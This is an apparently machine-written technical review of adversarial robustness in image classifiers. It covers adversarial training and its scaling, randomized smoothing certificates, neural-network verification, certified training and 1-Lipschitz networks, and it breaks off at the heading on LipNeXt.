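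Small networks also benefit from training on generated images. *Robust Alignment* (2026) reports about 50% for an 18-layer network trained with established methods, while the older leaderboard lists a network of the same design at 58.5% after training on 100 million generated images. Increasing network size gives a smaller but clear benefit. Under the 2023 recipe, a 28-layer WideResNet reached 67.3% and a 70-layer one reached 70.7%. Wu and colleagues then gained almost three points on their large transformer just by training it much longer.

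### Scaling laws and attacked images that people misread

Bartoldson and colleagues asked how far this could go. They trained eight sizes of WideResNet, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on between 5 and 100 million generated images from seven generators of varying quality. They then fitted a formula of the kind that language-model developers use to plan training:

error = A / N^α + B / D^β + E.

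N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and dataset grow, but E stays the same. Poorer images raise both B and E, so the error levels off at a higher value.

The fit showed that earlier record-holders had used networks too large for their data. A network with 79 million weights, trained with the same computation as the 2023 recipe, reached 71.6% robust accuracy, about one point more than the 2023 network with 267 million. The largest run, which used 300 million distinct generated images, reached 73.71% robust and 93.68% clean accuracy.

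The formula also predicts a plateau near 90%, even with unlimited images of perfect quality. Reaching it would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 leading 2024 chips. The best network had used a little over 10²¹ operations. The details of this prediction are unreliable because it extrapolates across nine orders of magnitude. The formula also describes only one family of networks, which does not include the transformer that later reached 75.0%.

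The explanation for the plateau is that some attacked images no longer fit their original labels. AutoAttack had fooled the best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled these attacked images, and for 727 of them the original label no longer fitted by the team's criteria. Some had become unrecognisable, and others clearly seemed to show something else. In 39% of the 727, most of the people made the same mistake as the network. Assuming people would have labelled all the remaining test images correctly, their average accuracy would be 90.5%, close to the predicted plateau.

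The study was small, with three labellers from the same team, and the match with the plateau may be partly luck. Still, it shows a fault in the benchmark. Adversarial examples are supposed to keep their true class, but at 8/255 about 7% of the test images apparently do not. With those images removed, the network scores 79.5% and the labellers score 96.5%. The attacks were designed to fool the network, so the human score does not measure how well people would do against attacks designed to fool them.

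### Newer claims

*VanillaBench* and others name MeanSparse (2024) as the most robust CIFAR-10 model, with 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy. MeanSparse takes the trained network with 73.71% robust accuracy and replaces activations close to their average with the average, which removes small variations that an attacker might exploit. This also creates flat spots where the gradient vanishes. RobustBench now lists 73.10% as the best known estimate of MeanSparse's robust accuracy, from an attack that uses BPDA to get past the flat spots. That is slightly below the original network, so the original ranks first. RobustBench reports that the same kind of attack lowered MeanSparse's robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 44.78% to 42.25%, again below the original network.

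That episode is a reason to be cautious about two claims from 2026. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, replaces the last layer of the 73.71% network with a rule that picks the class whose centre is nearest in latent space. In Wang's own test, robust accuracy rises from 74.1% to 76.4% and clean accuracy drops from 93.7% to 91.9%. The class centres depend partly on the other images in the batch, so the same image could get a different label in a different batch. Wang acknowledges that the design masks gradients and attacks smoother substitutes for it. This is the right approach, but nobody can be sure that these are the best substitutes.

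The other claim, from *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), does not involve adversarial training. The paper reports 76.6% for a randomised network under the version of AutoAttack for random defences, with gradients averaged over 20 draws. The leaderboard excludes random models, so this figure is not comparable with its scores. Evaluations with standard attacks have also overestimated the robustness of many randomised defences before. About 75% is the safer estimate of what adversarial training has achieved.

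### What it costs in clean accuracy

*VanillaBench* covers 186 robust models, and its fairest comparison is with an ordinary network of the same architecture. For about half the models it had to use a related architecture instead, so the last column counts only exact matches.

| Test | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Mean gap in clean accuracy | Gap, exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
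| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | −7.6 points | −7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | −3.5 points | −4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | −17.5 points | −14.0 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | −8.5 points | −8.5 points |

These gaps may understate how much adversarial training lowers accuracy. Many of the scores for ordinary networks come from the papers that introduced the architectures, while the newer robust models had better training recipes and sometimes millions of extra images. An ordinary network with the same advantages would probably score higher.

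The best ImageNet entry in *VanillaBench*, a large transformer with MeanSparse added, has 78.8% clean and 62.1% robust accuracy, though the robust figure could be too high for the same reason as on CIFAR-10. Similar transformers without MeanSparse do about as well. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists one with 79.7% clean and 62.3% robust accuracy on a sample of 1,000 images, compared with 71.0% and 42.2% for a convolutional network with less than a quarter as many weights.

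### Is the cost inherent?

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras et al., 2019) uses a simple artificial dataset to argue that some of the accuracy lost through adversarial training is unavoidable. Suppose, for illustration, that one feature of each input points to the right class 95% of the time, and its values are too far apart for an attacker to flip. Ten thousand other features are each almost useless alone, because they lean towards the right class by only 0.03, with independent noise of standard deviation 1. Their average has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so it gives the right answer 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who shifts each weak feature by 0.06 can reverse the lean, making the average wrong 99.9% of the time. A classifier that is robust to this attack has to ignore the weak features, which limits its accuracy to 95%.

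More data would not help here, because the most accurate classifier and the most robust one use different features. The theorem proves that accuracy and robustness can conflict, but it does not establish whether photographs resemble this dataset or how much of the observed gap comes from this conflict.

One reply, from Tianyu Pang and his co-authors in 2022, is that the conflict between accuracy and robustness comes from how robustness is defined. The usual objective trains the model to give the same answer everywhere in the box, although the correct probabilities should change slightly as the image changes. They argue that accuracy and robustness can be reconciled under a definition that lets the model follow those changes. The attacked images that people misread give this reply some support, because training a network to label an image "horse" when it no longer shows a horse teaches the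 network something false.

Experiments with generated images give a more practical answer to whether robustness must reduce clean accuracy. In Wu and colleagues' test, more data raised both clean and robust accuracy by 17 points, so much of the early loss of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 came from a shortage of images. Their best transformer reaches 95.8% clean accuracy, about the same as an ordinary WideResNet, although the best ordinary classifiers reach 99.5%. On CIFAR-100 it reaches 82.5%, against 96.1% for the best ordinary model. This evidence suggests that a large loss of clean accuracy is avoidable on the easiest photographs, but it doesn't settle the question for harder ones. The choice of β and Wang's new last layer also show that, once the data and the network are fixed, designers usually have to trade some clean accuracy for robustness, or the reverse.

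### Attacks outside the training budget

Adversarial training teaches a network to be stable only within the range of perturbations that the developer chose. Mądry and colleagues found that their networks did at least as well against attacks with smaller budgets than the one used in training, but their digit classifier failed abruptly when the budget was slightly larger. The classifier also resisted some attacks measured in ℓ2, but resistance to attacks in one norm carries over only partly to others. Across ten CIFAR-10 models from the leaderboard, *Auto-ART* reports an average gap of 23.5 points when robustness is judged by the worst result across several norms.

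Training on visible alterations has the same limit. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, laid semi-transparent geometric patterns over ImageNet photographs and fine-tuned three networks with half of the training images masked. The networks could then handle patterns with new shapes but not new colours. Developers can add each new kind of attack to the training data, but attackers can then choose one that it doesn't include. Six people shown masked photographs from ten easy classes scored above 93% at every level of opacity.

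### Whether robust networks categorise as people do

Two findings gave reason to hope that adversarial training would make networks classify images more as people do. Images that fool robust networks often mislead people as well, and in earlier tests on small images, when a robust network and an ordinary one disagreed, people tended to agree with the robust one.

Reznik and colleagues searched the input space of an image generator for pictures that two robust ImageNet classifiers confidently placed in different classes, such as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels for 1,008 of these pictures, with ten people judging each one. The four classifiers matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on the pictures made to target them. A person's choice matched that of the majority of the other participants about 86% of the time.

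The four classifiers necessarily average 50% agreement with people, because each picture targets two of them and every answer agrees with exactly one. A network with human-like categories would have done clearly better than the others, but none of the four did. Stronger evidence comes from 17 other robust models that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The more robust of these models matched people's answers no better than the less robust ones.

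All 21 models were robust, so the study does not show whether adversarial training brought them closer to human categories than ordinary training would have. Its images were also far from any training photograph, and the min-max objective does not directly constrain the network on such inputs.

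## Randomized smoothing: certificates from majority votes under noise

A better attack could lower any of the robust accuracies in the previous section, but a certificate holds against every attack within its radius. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) made certificates practical for full-size photographs. The method treats the network as a black box, so it works with any architecture.

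### The smoothed classifier

Take any classifier f, called the base classifier. Make many copies of the image x, add fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every colour value of each copy, and let f label them all. The smoothed classifier g returns the most common label:

g(x) = the class c for which the probability that f(x + noise) = c is largest.

A small adversarial change barely affects this vote, because the noise is much larger. An ImageNet image of 224 × 224 pixels holds 150,528 numbers, so noise with σ = 0.5 has a Euclidean length of about 194. Cohen and colleagues certified radii between 0.5 and 3.

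The base classifier must recognise noisy images, which ordinary networks can't do, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) smoothed ImageNet classifiers with σ = 0.5. They certified 45.4% of images at radius 0.5 when training had included noisy images, and 0.2% when it had used only clean ones.

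### The radius and why it holds

Let pA be the probability that f assigns a noisy copy to the leading class, and pB the probability for the runner-up. The smoothed classifier's label cannot change within an ℓ2 distance of

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. It turns 0.5 into 0, about 0.84 into 1 and about 0.977 into 2.

The proof bounds how much the vote can change when the image moves by δ. The distribution of noisy copies moves by δ too, but the old and new distributions overlap heavily when δ is short compared with σ. As a result, each class's probability, after the transform Φ⁻¹, changes by at most ‖δ‖/σ. The leading class can fall by that much from Φ⁻¹(pA), and the runner-up can rise by that much from Φ⁻¹(pB). The two cannot meet until 2‖δ‖/σ equals the initial gap, Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB), and solving for ‖δ‖ gives R.

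The limit of 1/σ comes from the worst-case base classifier, which has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. Its share of votes for the leading class falls to exactly Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ), where Φ reverses the transform, and every other base classifier with the same pA keeps at least that share. Two earlier teams had proved smaller radii for the same construction. Cohen and colleagues proved a larger one and showed that it cannot be improved without knowing more about f than its two probabilities.

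Suppose σ = 0.5 and pA is at least 0.99. The other classes share at most 0.01, so

R = 0.25 × (2.326 + 2.326) ≈ 1.16.

An attacker who moves the image by 1.0 can reduce the leading class's share from 99% to about 63%, but no further. The guarantee ends at 1.16, where the share could fall to 50%.

When pB is unknown, one can safely assume that all the remaining votes go to one rival, so pB = 1 − pA. The formula then simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(pA), which gives a radius only if the leading class wins more than half the votes. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that using both probabilities can certify an image even when no class has a majority. For example, with σ = 0.5, if the leading class has 40% of the votes and the runner-up has 10%, the certified radius is about 0.26.

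### From votes to a certificate

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so the procedure estimates it by sampling:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most common label as the guess.
2. Classify 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count the votes for that guess.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound on pA, the lowest value that is still plausible given the count.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the label and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

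The second sample has to be fresh because reusing the first would make a class that happened to do well in it look stronger than it is. Cohen and colleagues set the failure rate α to 0.001, so the chance of issuing a false certificate for any one image is at most 0.1%. Over 10,000 images, that allows about ten false certificates on average. An attacker cannot push the chance above 0.1% by choosing the image, because the randomness comes from the defender's own draws.

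Sampling also limits the radius. Even if all n copies get the same label, the most that one can conclude is that pA is at least α^(1/n). For n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, this is about 0.99993, and

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(0.99993) ≈ 3.8σ.

This cap applies even to a classifier that gives every image the same label, whose true radius is infinite. With 10,000 copies the cap is about 3.2σ, so using ten times as many adds only 0.6σ. Reaching 5σ would take about 24 million copies. Tightening the failure rate from one false certificate in a thousand to one in a million lowers the cap only from 3.8σ to about 3.6σ.

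Predicting a label without a radius takes far less computation. With 100 copies and σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image and got 65% right. They abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close to decide. An attacker can exploit this by moving an image almost to the edge of its radius, where the vote is nearly tied. The system would then often refuse to answer, though the label would not become wrong.

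### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

In 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet test images at radius 0.5 and 12% at radius 3. No other kind of certified defence had worked on ImageNet. A radius of 1 covers, for example, a change of about 25 brightness levels in each of 100 colour values, or about eight levels in each of 1,000.

The main drawback was lower accuracy on unattacked images. The classifier with 49% certified accuracy got 67% of these images right, and the one with 12% got only 44%. Training one network to classify well under heavy noise is difficult, and for three years most progress came from better training methods.

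Denoised smoothing, introduced in 2020, cleans each noisy copy with a denoiser and then labels the result with an ordinary classifier. The proof assumes nothing about f, so it still holds when f is a denoiser followed by a classifier. With the first denoisers, which were built for this purpose, certified accuracy was only 33% at radius 0.5.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the custom denoiser with a public diffusion model, which is already trained to remove Gaussian noise. They fed the denoised images to a public classifier with 88.6% accuracy and retrained neither model. The only new step was to look up the diffusion model's setting for noise of size σ. The method certified 71.1% of 1,000 test images at radius 0.5, 14 percentage points more than any earlier method.

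Carlini and colleagues attributed part of the gain to how diffusion models are trained. On CIFAR-10 images with noise of σ = 0.5, a classifier was right 60.1% of the time when the images were first cleaned by a denoiser trained only on that noise level, and 72.3% of the time when the denoiser was trained on the full range of levels. They also ran the diffusion model once per noisy copy instead of in the usual many small steps. The many-step process adds fresh noise at each step and adds details that were not in the original, which can turn the picture into another class. A many-step method without added noise did better than the single step, but needed 35 runs of the model for each copy.

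No single classifier achieved all of the team's best results. The table gives the certified accuracy on ImageNet at each noise level.

| Noise σ | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 35.5% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

The zeros occur because the number of samples limits the radius that can be certified. With 10,000 noisy copies per image, σ = 0.25 cannot certify a radius above 0.8, however stable the classifier is. Larger radii need more noise, which destroys image detail and lowers accuracy at smaller radii.

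### Results since 2022

Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, fine-tuned the classifier on the denoiser's mistakes. They used a form of adversarial training that perturbs the noise. For each training image, they searched for noise that the denoiser would remove badly enough to mislead the classifier, then trained on the result. The next table compares their ImageNet results with earlier ones, using the best noise level for each radius.

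| Method | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on noisy images, 2019 | 49% | 37% | 29% | 19% | 12% |
| Best of the specially trained classifiers, up to 2022 | 57% | 45% | 40% | 30% | 23% |
| Diffusion denoiser, nothing retrained, 2022 | 71% | 54% | 38% | 30% | 13% |
| Fine-tuning on the denoiser's worst mistakes, 2025 | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% | 29% |

The results in the last row come from only 100 test images, so their margin of error is about nine points either way. Hedayatnia and colleagues also report 68% at radius 0.5 for a classifier fine-tuned on ordinary denoised images, so their method leads by six images at that radius. The advantage at larger radii is more convincing because it appears at every radius from 1.5 up, though it is small at 2.0.

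Another approach is to choose the noise level σ separately for each image. The proof fails if σ varies freely with the input, because an attacker could push the image to where a different σ applies. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) proved in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* that the certificate still holds if σ is constant within the certified radius. They use one smoothed model to choose σ and certify that choice, and a second to label the image using that σ. The final radius is the smaller of the two models' certified radii. Certification took 22.6 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 14.1 for ordinary smoothing.

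On ImageNet, this classifier reached certified accuracies of 60.6%, 48.0% and 33.6% at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. These figures are higher than those of an earlier method with variable noise, but the diffusion method with σ fixed at 0.5 scored 64.4%, 52.4% and 34.8% in the same tests, without fine-tuning. At radius 2.0, where fixed noise of 0.5 cannot certify any inputs, this classifier reached 17.0%. Variable noise lets one classifier cover a wider range of radii, but it has not raised the best accuracy at any of them.

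### Cutting the number of samples

Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image on a 2018 graphics card. At that rate, certifying all 50,000 images in the standard ImageNet test would take more than 1,500 hours.

The safest way to speed up certification is to draw fewer noisy samples, which keeps the original guarantee. Suppose 99% of the noisy copies get the same label. The certified radius is about 2.29σ with 100,000 copies and still about 1.98σ with 1,000, so using a hundredth of the samples shrinks the radius by less than a seventh. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) derives general approximations for this reduction and applies them to models that take both images and text. Sampling can also stop as soon as the vote is clear, provided that the statistics account for repeated checking. Lin and colleagues timed a 2024 method of this kind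 at 24.9 seconds per ImageNet image, against 123.5 for the standard procedure, with almost identical certified accuracy.

In *RRISE*, Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) replace the vote with a prediction of its result. They train a second network, the surrogate, to estimate from the clean image what share of noisy copies the base classifier would assign to each class. On a separate set of images, they measure how far the surrogate overestimates the leading share, then set a margin that covers the error on nearly all of them. They subtract this margin from the surrogate's predictions. If the surrogate predicts 97% and the margin is four points, the radius is σΦ⁻¹(0.93), or about 1.48σ. One run of the surrogate replaces up to 10,000 runs of the base classifier, and certified accuracy stays within 0.84 points of the figure obtained by sampling. After about 100,000 images, the computation saved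 exceeds the computation used in preparation.

However, the surrogate's guarantee is weaker than the original one. The margin is valid for images from the same source as the calibration images, and an attacker's images are not. An attacker could search for an image on which the surrogate is badly overconfident, which is the usual way to attack a network. In addition, the certificate covers the smoothed classifier, but the user sees the surrogate's label. The two classifiers probably agree on the original image when the radius is positive, but the certificate doesn't guarantee that the surrogate's label stays the same on nearby images.

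Lin and colleagues avoid using noisy copies of the image. They treat the network as linear around the image, calculate how noise would spread through it, and sample from a simple distribution fitted to the result. This takes 10.8 seconds per ImageNet image and yields 58.2% at radius 0.5 without any noise training. This result should not count as certified in Cohen and colleagues' sense, because the confidence bound covers only the samples from the fitted distribution, not the error of the fit. When Lin and colleagues counted real votes for classifiers trained without noise, they could certify only 0.2% of images. With 100,000 votes per image, sampling error cannot explain such a large gap. The approximation assumes small noise, but σ = 0.5 is not small.

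Sampling requires even more computation for segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) cites a smoothing method that needs 1,204 seconds for one street scene. The paper's own network gets its certificates from limits on its weights and is about 600 times faster than smoothing methods with comparable certificates. In classification, smoothing still certifies larger radii, up to about 3 compared with about 0.5 for weight-based methods, according to *Robust Certificates for Neural Networks* (Delattre and Cao, 2025).

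### Per-pixel budgets in high dimension

Gaussian smoothing certifies robustness within a Euclidean distance, but the most common threat model limits the change to each colour value. Changing all d values by ε moves the image a Euclidean distance of ε√d, so a certified radius R guarantees robustness under this threat model only for ε up to R/√d. For an ImageNet image, √d is about 388, so a radius of 1 covers changes of up to about 0.0026 per value, or two thirds of one brightness level.

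The usual ImageNet budget of 4/255 corresponds to a length of 6.1. With 100,000 samples, the certified radius is at most 3.8σ, so certifying even one image at that distance would require σ of at least 1.6 and a unanimous vote. Adversarially trained networks keep about 62% accuracy under attack at this budget.

CIFAR-10 images are much smaller, but the gap is still wide. A perturbation within the usual budget of 8/255 can have a Euclidean length of up to 1.74. The best certified accuracy at radius 1.75 in Sun and colleagues' main comparison is 8.8%, while the best adversarially trained network scores about 75% under AutoAttack. These figures are a lower and an upper limit on robust accuracy, respectively, but smoothing still offers very little to a user who needs a proof for this threat model.

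Cohen and colleagues argue that high resolution is less of a problem than it seems, because larger images tolerate more noise. Averaging each 4 × 4 block of a 224-pixel image gives a 56-pixel image with a quarter of the noise. If σ could grow in proportion to the image's width, the per-pixel guarantee would stay the same. In practice, the diffusion method's accuracy is already 23 points lower at σ = 1 than at σ = 0.25. Other noise distributions may not help either. Avrim Blum and his co-authors argued in 2020 that random smoothing might be unable to certify ℓ∞ robustness for high-dimensional images.

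### Stable is not the same as correct

A certificate can be valid even when the predicted label is wrong. If the base classifier labels 99% of the noisy copies of a wolf photograph "husky", the procedure with σ = 0.5 certifies a radius of about 1.16, the same as for a photograph of a real husky with the same vote share.

Certified accuracy excludes wrong predictions that are certified as robust, but a deployed system has only the prediction and the radius. Brau and colleagues note that certifying correctness would require knowing the true label at prediction time, which no current method comes close to allowing.

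A certificate is still useful when the image may already have been attacked. If the system certifies an altered image at a radius larger than the attacker's budget, the classifier must give the original image the same label. The attack therefore did not change the prediction, though the prediction may be wrong for both images.

The procedure also does not reject out-of-distribution inputs, because it abstains only when the vote is close. A cat-and-dog classifier may label almost every noisy copy of a fox image "dog", in which case the procedure certifies that label with a large radius.

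## Certificates computed from the network's own weights

Randomized smoothing certifies a network only by sampling its outputs, so each certificate takes thousands of runs and has a small chance of being false. A verifier can instead use the network's weights to prove a bound on how far a change in the input can move the output, but on an ordinary network this bound is usually either very slow to compute or very loose. LipNeXt, an image classifier from January 2026, avoids this problem by using only layers that cannot amplify a change in their input.

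### Why exact verification is hard

A verifier takes a network, an image and a budget ε, and tries to prove that every image within the budget gets the same label. Given enough time, a complete verifier always finds either a proof or a counterexample. An incomplete verifier is faster but may return "unknown". The margin is the logit of the correct class minus the logit of a rival class, and both kinds of verifier look for its smallest possible value within the budget. If that value is above zero for every rival, no permitted change can alter the label.

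The difficulty comes from ReLU, the usual non-linear step, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If we know which ReLUs receive negative numbers, the network is a linear function and its smallest margin is easy to find. But if n ReLUs could receive either negative or positive numbers, there are up to 2ⁿ cases. Guy Katz and his co-authors proved in 2017 that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network.

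*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of test problems from the yearly contest for verifiers in which networks encode logic puzzles made of clauses such as "a or b or not c". With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can compute max(0, c − a − b), which is 1 if this clause is broken and 0 if it holds. One output of the network shows whether all the clauses hold, and another shows whether every input is exactly 0 or 1. Finding a counterexample then means solving the puzzle, so a verifier that was fast on every network would also solve every such puzzle quickly.

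### Pushing a box through two neurons

The cheapest incomplete method is interval bound propagation (IBP), which replaces every number in the network with a range. Suppose an input has two values, both 0.5, and the budget is 0.1, so each value can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. Let the layer and the margin be

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂), margin = h₂ − h₁ − 0.75.

The original input has a margin of 1 − 0 − 0.75 = 0.25, so its label is correct. Over the whole box, x₁ − x₂ ranges from −0.2 to 0.2, so h₁ is between 0 and 0.2, while h₂ is between 0.8 and 1.2. IBP combines the smallest h₂ with the largest h₁ and gets a lower bound of 0.8 − 0.2 − 0.75 = −0.15, which doesn't show whether the label can change. The bound is too low because h₂ is 0.8 only when both inputs are 0.4, and then h₁ is 0.

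Linear relaxation is tighter because it keeps track of how each neuron depends on the inputs. Between −0.2 and 0.2, the ReLU's graph never rises above the straight line joining its two ends, so h₁ ≤ 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 0.1. Substituting this into the margin gives

margin ≥ 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.85,

which is smallest when both inputs are 0.4. The bound is then −0.05, which is closer but still not a proof.

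Branch-and-bound completes the proof by splitting the box where the ReLU changes slope. If x₁ ≥ x₂, then h₁ is exactly x₁ − x₂ and the margin is 2x₂ − 0.75. If x₁ ≤ x₂, then h₁ is 0 and the margin is x₁ + x₂ − 0.75. Both margins are at least 0.05, so the label stays the same throughout the box. This example needed one split, but each further split can double the number of cases, so complete verifiers sometimes run out of time.

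The winner of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxation with branch-and-bound and uses gradients to choose the slopes of the lines. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with an AI coding agent, came second with 3,108. A deliberately simple entry, which ran an attack and then linear relaxation without splitting, proved 544 properties, compared with the winner's 1,982, though it also handled fewer types of problem.

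These totals are weak evidence about large networks, because contributors chose the problems to suit current verifiers. For example, the competition's two vision transformers each have fewer than 80,000 weights and about 60% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the perturbation budget is only 1/255.

### Training a network to be provable

A network can resist attacks and still be very hard to certify. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, trained a CIFAR-10 network adversarially and measured 73.3% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 2/255. A complete verifier certified only 1.2% of the 500 images tested. Most of the gap probably comes from images where the network is robust but the verifier couldn't prove it, rather than from adversarial examples that AutoAttack failed to find.

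Certified training makes robustness easier to prove by including the verifier's bound in the training loss. It computes the smallest margins that IBP allows and minimises the loss at those margins. This loss is an upper bound on the worst-case loss, whereas adversarial training minimises only a lower bound. Surprisingly, the loosest bounds work best for training. De Palma attributes this to their smoothness, since tighter bounds change more abruptly as the weights change and are harder to optimise.

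Training on IBP bounds alone lowers clean accuracy a lot, so newer methods bring attacks back in. One of the best, MTL-IBP, minimises a weighted average:

α × (error under the IBP bound) + (1 − α) × (error on an attacked image).

Another, SABR, passes a smaller box around an attacked image through the network. Checking only this box would not prove robustness over the full budget, but a complete verifier checks that after training. The table gives Ladner and colleagues' results for networks trained with MTL-IBP, with α,β-CROWN allowed up to 1,000 seconds per image. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes and 64×64-pixel images.

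| Images and ℓ∞ budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

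At 2/255, the wide network has lower certified accuracy than the standard network, but it may be just as robust. If every unfinished case were safe, its robust accuracy would be 74.6% and the standard network's would be 72.6%.

At the usual perturbation budget of 8/255, the best adversarially trained network has 95.8% clean accuracy and 75.0% under AutoAttack, so requiring a proof at this budget sacrifices a lot of accuracy. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) conclude in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that progress at this budget has stalled. They tuned four methods equally thoroughly, and plain IBP, published in 2018, was still among the best for users who want higher clean accuracy. They note that researchers commonly tune these methods on the test images. Every method did worse when Kaulen et al. tuned it on held-out training images instead, so published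 scores are probably somewhat too high.

De Palma improved the trade-off by also training the certified network to match the latent features of an adversarially trained one. At 2/255, this raised clean accuracy from 79.8% to 81.6% and certified accuracy from 63.5% to 64.4%. At 8/255, clean accuracy rose by one percentage point but certified accuracy barely changed. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks are fundamentally limited at this perturbation size, since networks with a built-in bound on amplification do better there.

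### A certificate from one number

That limit is the Lipschitz constant. A network F has Lipschitz constant L if L is the smallest number for which

‖F(x′) − F(x)‖ ≤ L × ‖x′ − x‖

for all pairs of inputs. In other words, the logits never move more than L times as far as the image does. Any larger number is also a valid bound, and a network is 1-Lipschitz if the inequality holds with L = 1.

With Euclidean distance, the certificate follows in a few lines. Suppose the top logit leads the runner-up by a margin M. To change the label, an attacker must lower the first by some amount a and raise the second by some amount b, with a + b at least M. The logits then move a distance of at least √(a² + b²), which is smallest when a and b are both M/2 and equals M/√2. An image change of length r moves the logits by at most L × r, so the label is safe for any change shorter than

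R = M / (L√2).

If L = 1 and the top two logits are 2.1 and 1.4, the margin is 0.7 and the radius is about 0.495. Papers on these networks usually report certified accuracy at radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, or about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42, so this image would count towards all three figures. The largest radius covers a change of about eleven brightness levels in each of 100 colour values.

Computing the certificate takes one run of the network and a subtraction, and the certificate has no failure probability. Massena and colleagues extended it to segmentation, where an attacker has a single budget for changing the labels of many pixels. They sort the pixels by margin and bound the damage by counting how many of the lowest-margin pixels the attacker could flip within that budget. Computing this bound for a street scene of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels takes less than a tenth of a second.

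### Why the layers should be orthogonal

Every network made of linear layers and ReLUs has a Lipschitz constant, but finding it exactly is impractical. A simple upper bound is the product of the layers' constants. For a linear layer, the constant is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, and for ReLU it is 1.

The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is usually far larger than the network's true constant. Take a layer that doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, followed by one that halves the first and doubles the second. Each has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, but together they return every vector unchanged, so the true constant is 1. The product is exact only if the direction each layer stretches most is carried onto the direction the next layer stretches most. With twenty layers that each have a constant of 2, the product exceeds a million, and even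 a margin of 10 gives a certified radius below 0.00001.

Orthogonal matrices remove this looseness. They rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length, so the Lipschitz constant of a stack of them and the product bound are both exactly 1. If the activations are also 1-Lipschitz, the whole network is 1-Lipschitz.

The margins still have to be large. Dividing an ordinary network's logits by its Lipschitz constant would make it 1-Lipschitz, but would shrink its margins by the same factor. Developers therefore also change the training error, for instance by subtracting √2 × ε from the correct class's logit before computing cross-entropy. Training can't enlarge a 1-Lipschitz network's margins by scaling up its logits, so it has to move the class boundaries away from the training images. In Brau and colleagues' comparison of two networks on one CIFAR-10 image, the ordinary network had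 a margin of 10.2, but moving the image a distance of about 0.07 was enough to eliminate it. The 1-Lipschitz network certified a radius of 0.24.

There are three ways to keep the matrices orthogonal. Adding a penalty to the training error is simple but makes them only approximately orthogonal. A formula can turn unrestricted numbers into an orthogonal matrix, but training must then evaluate and differentiate the formula for every layer at every step. The third way is to start with orthogonal matrices and restrict the optimiser to steps that keep them so.

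### Inside LipNeXt

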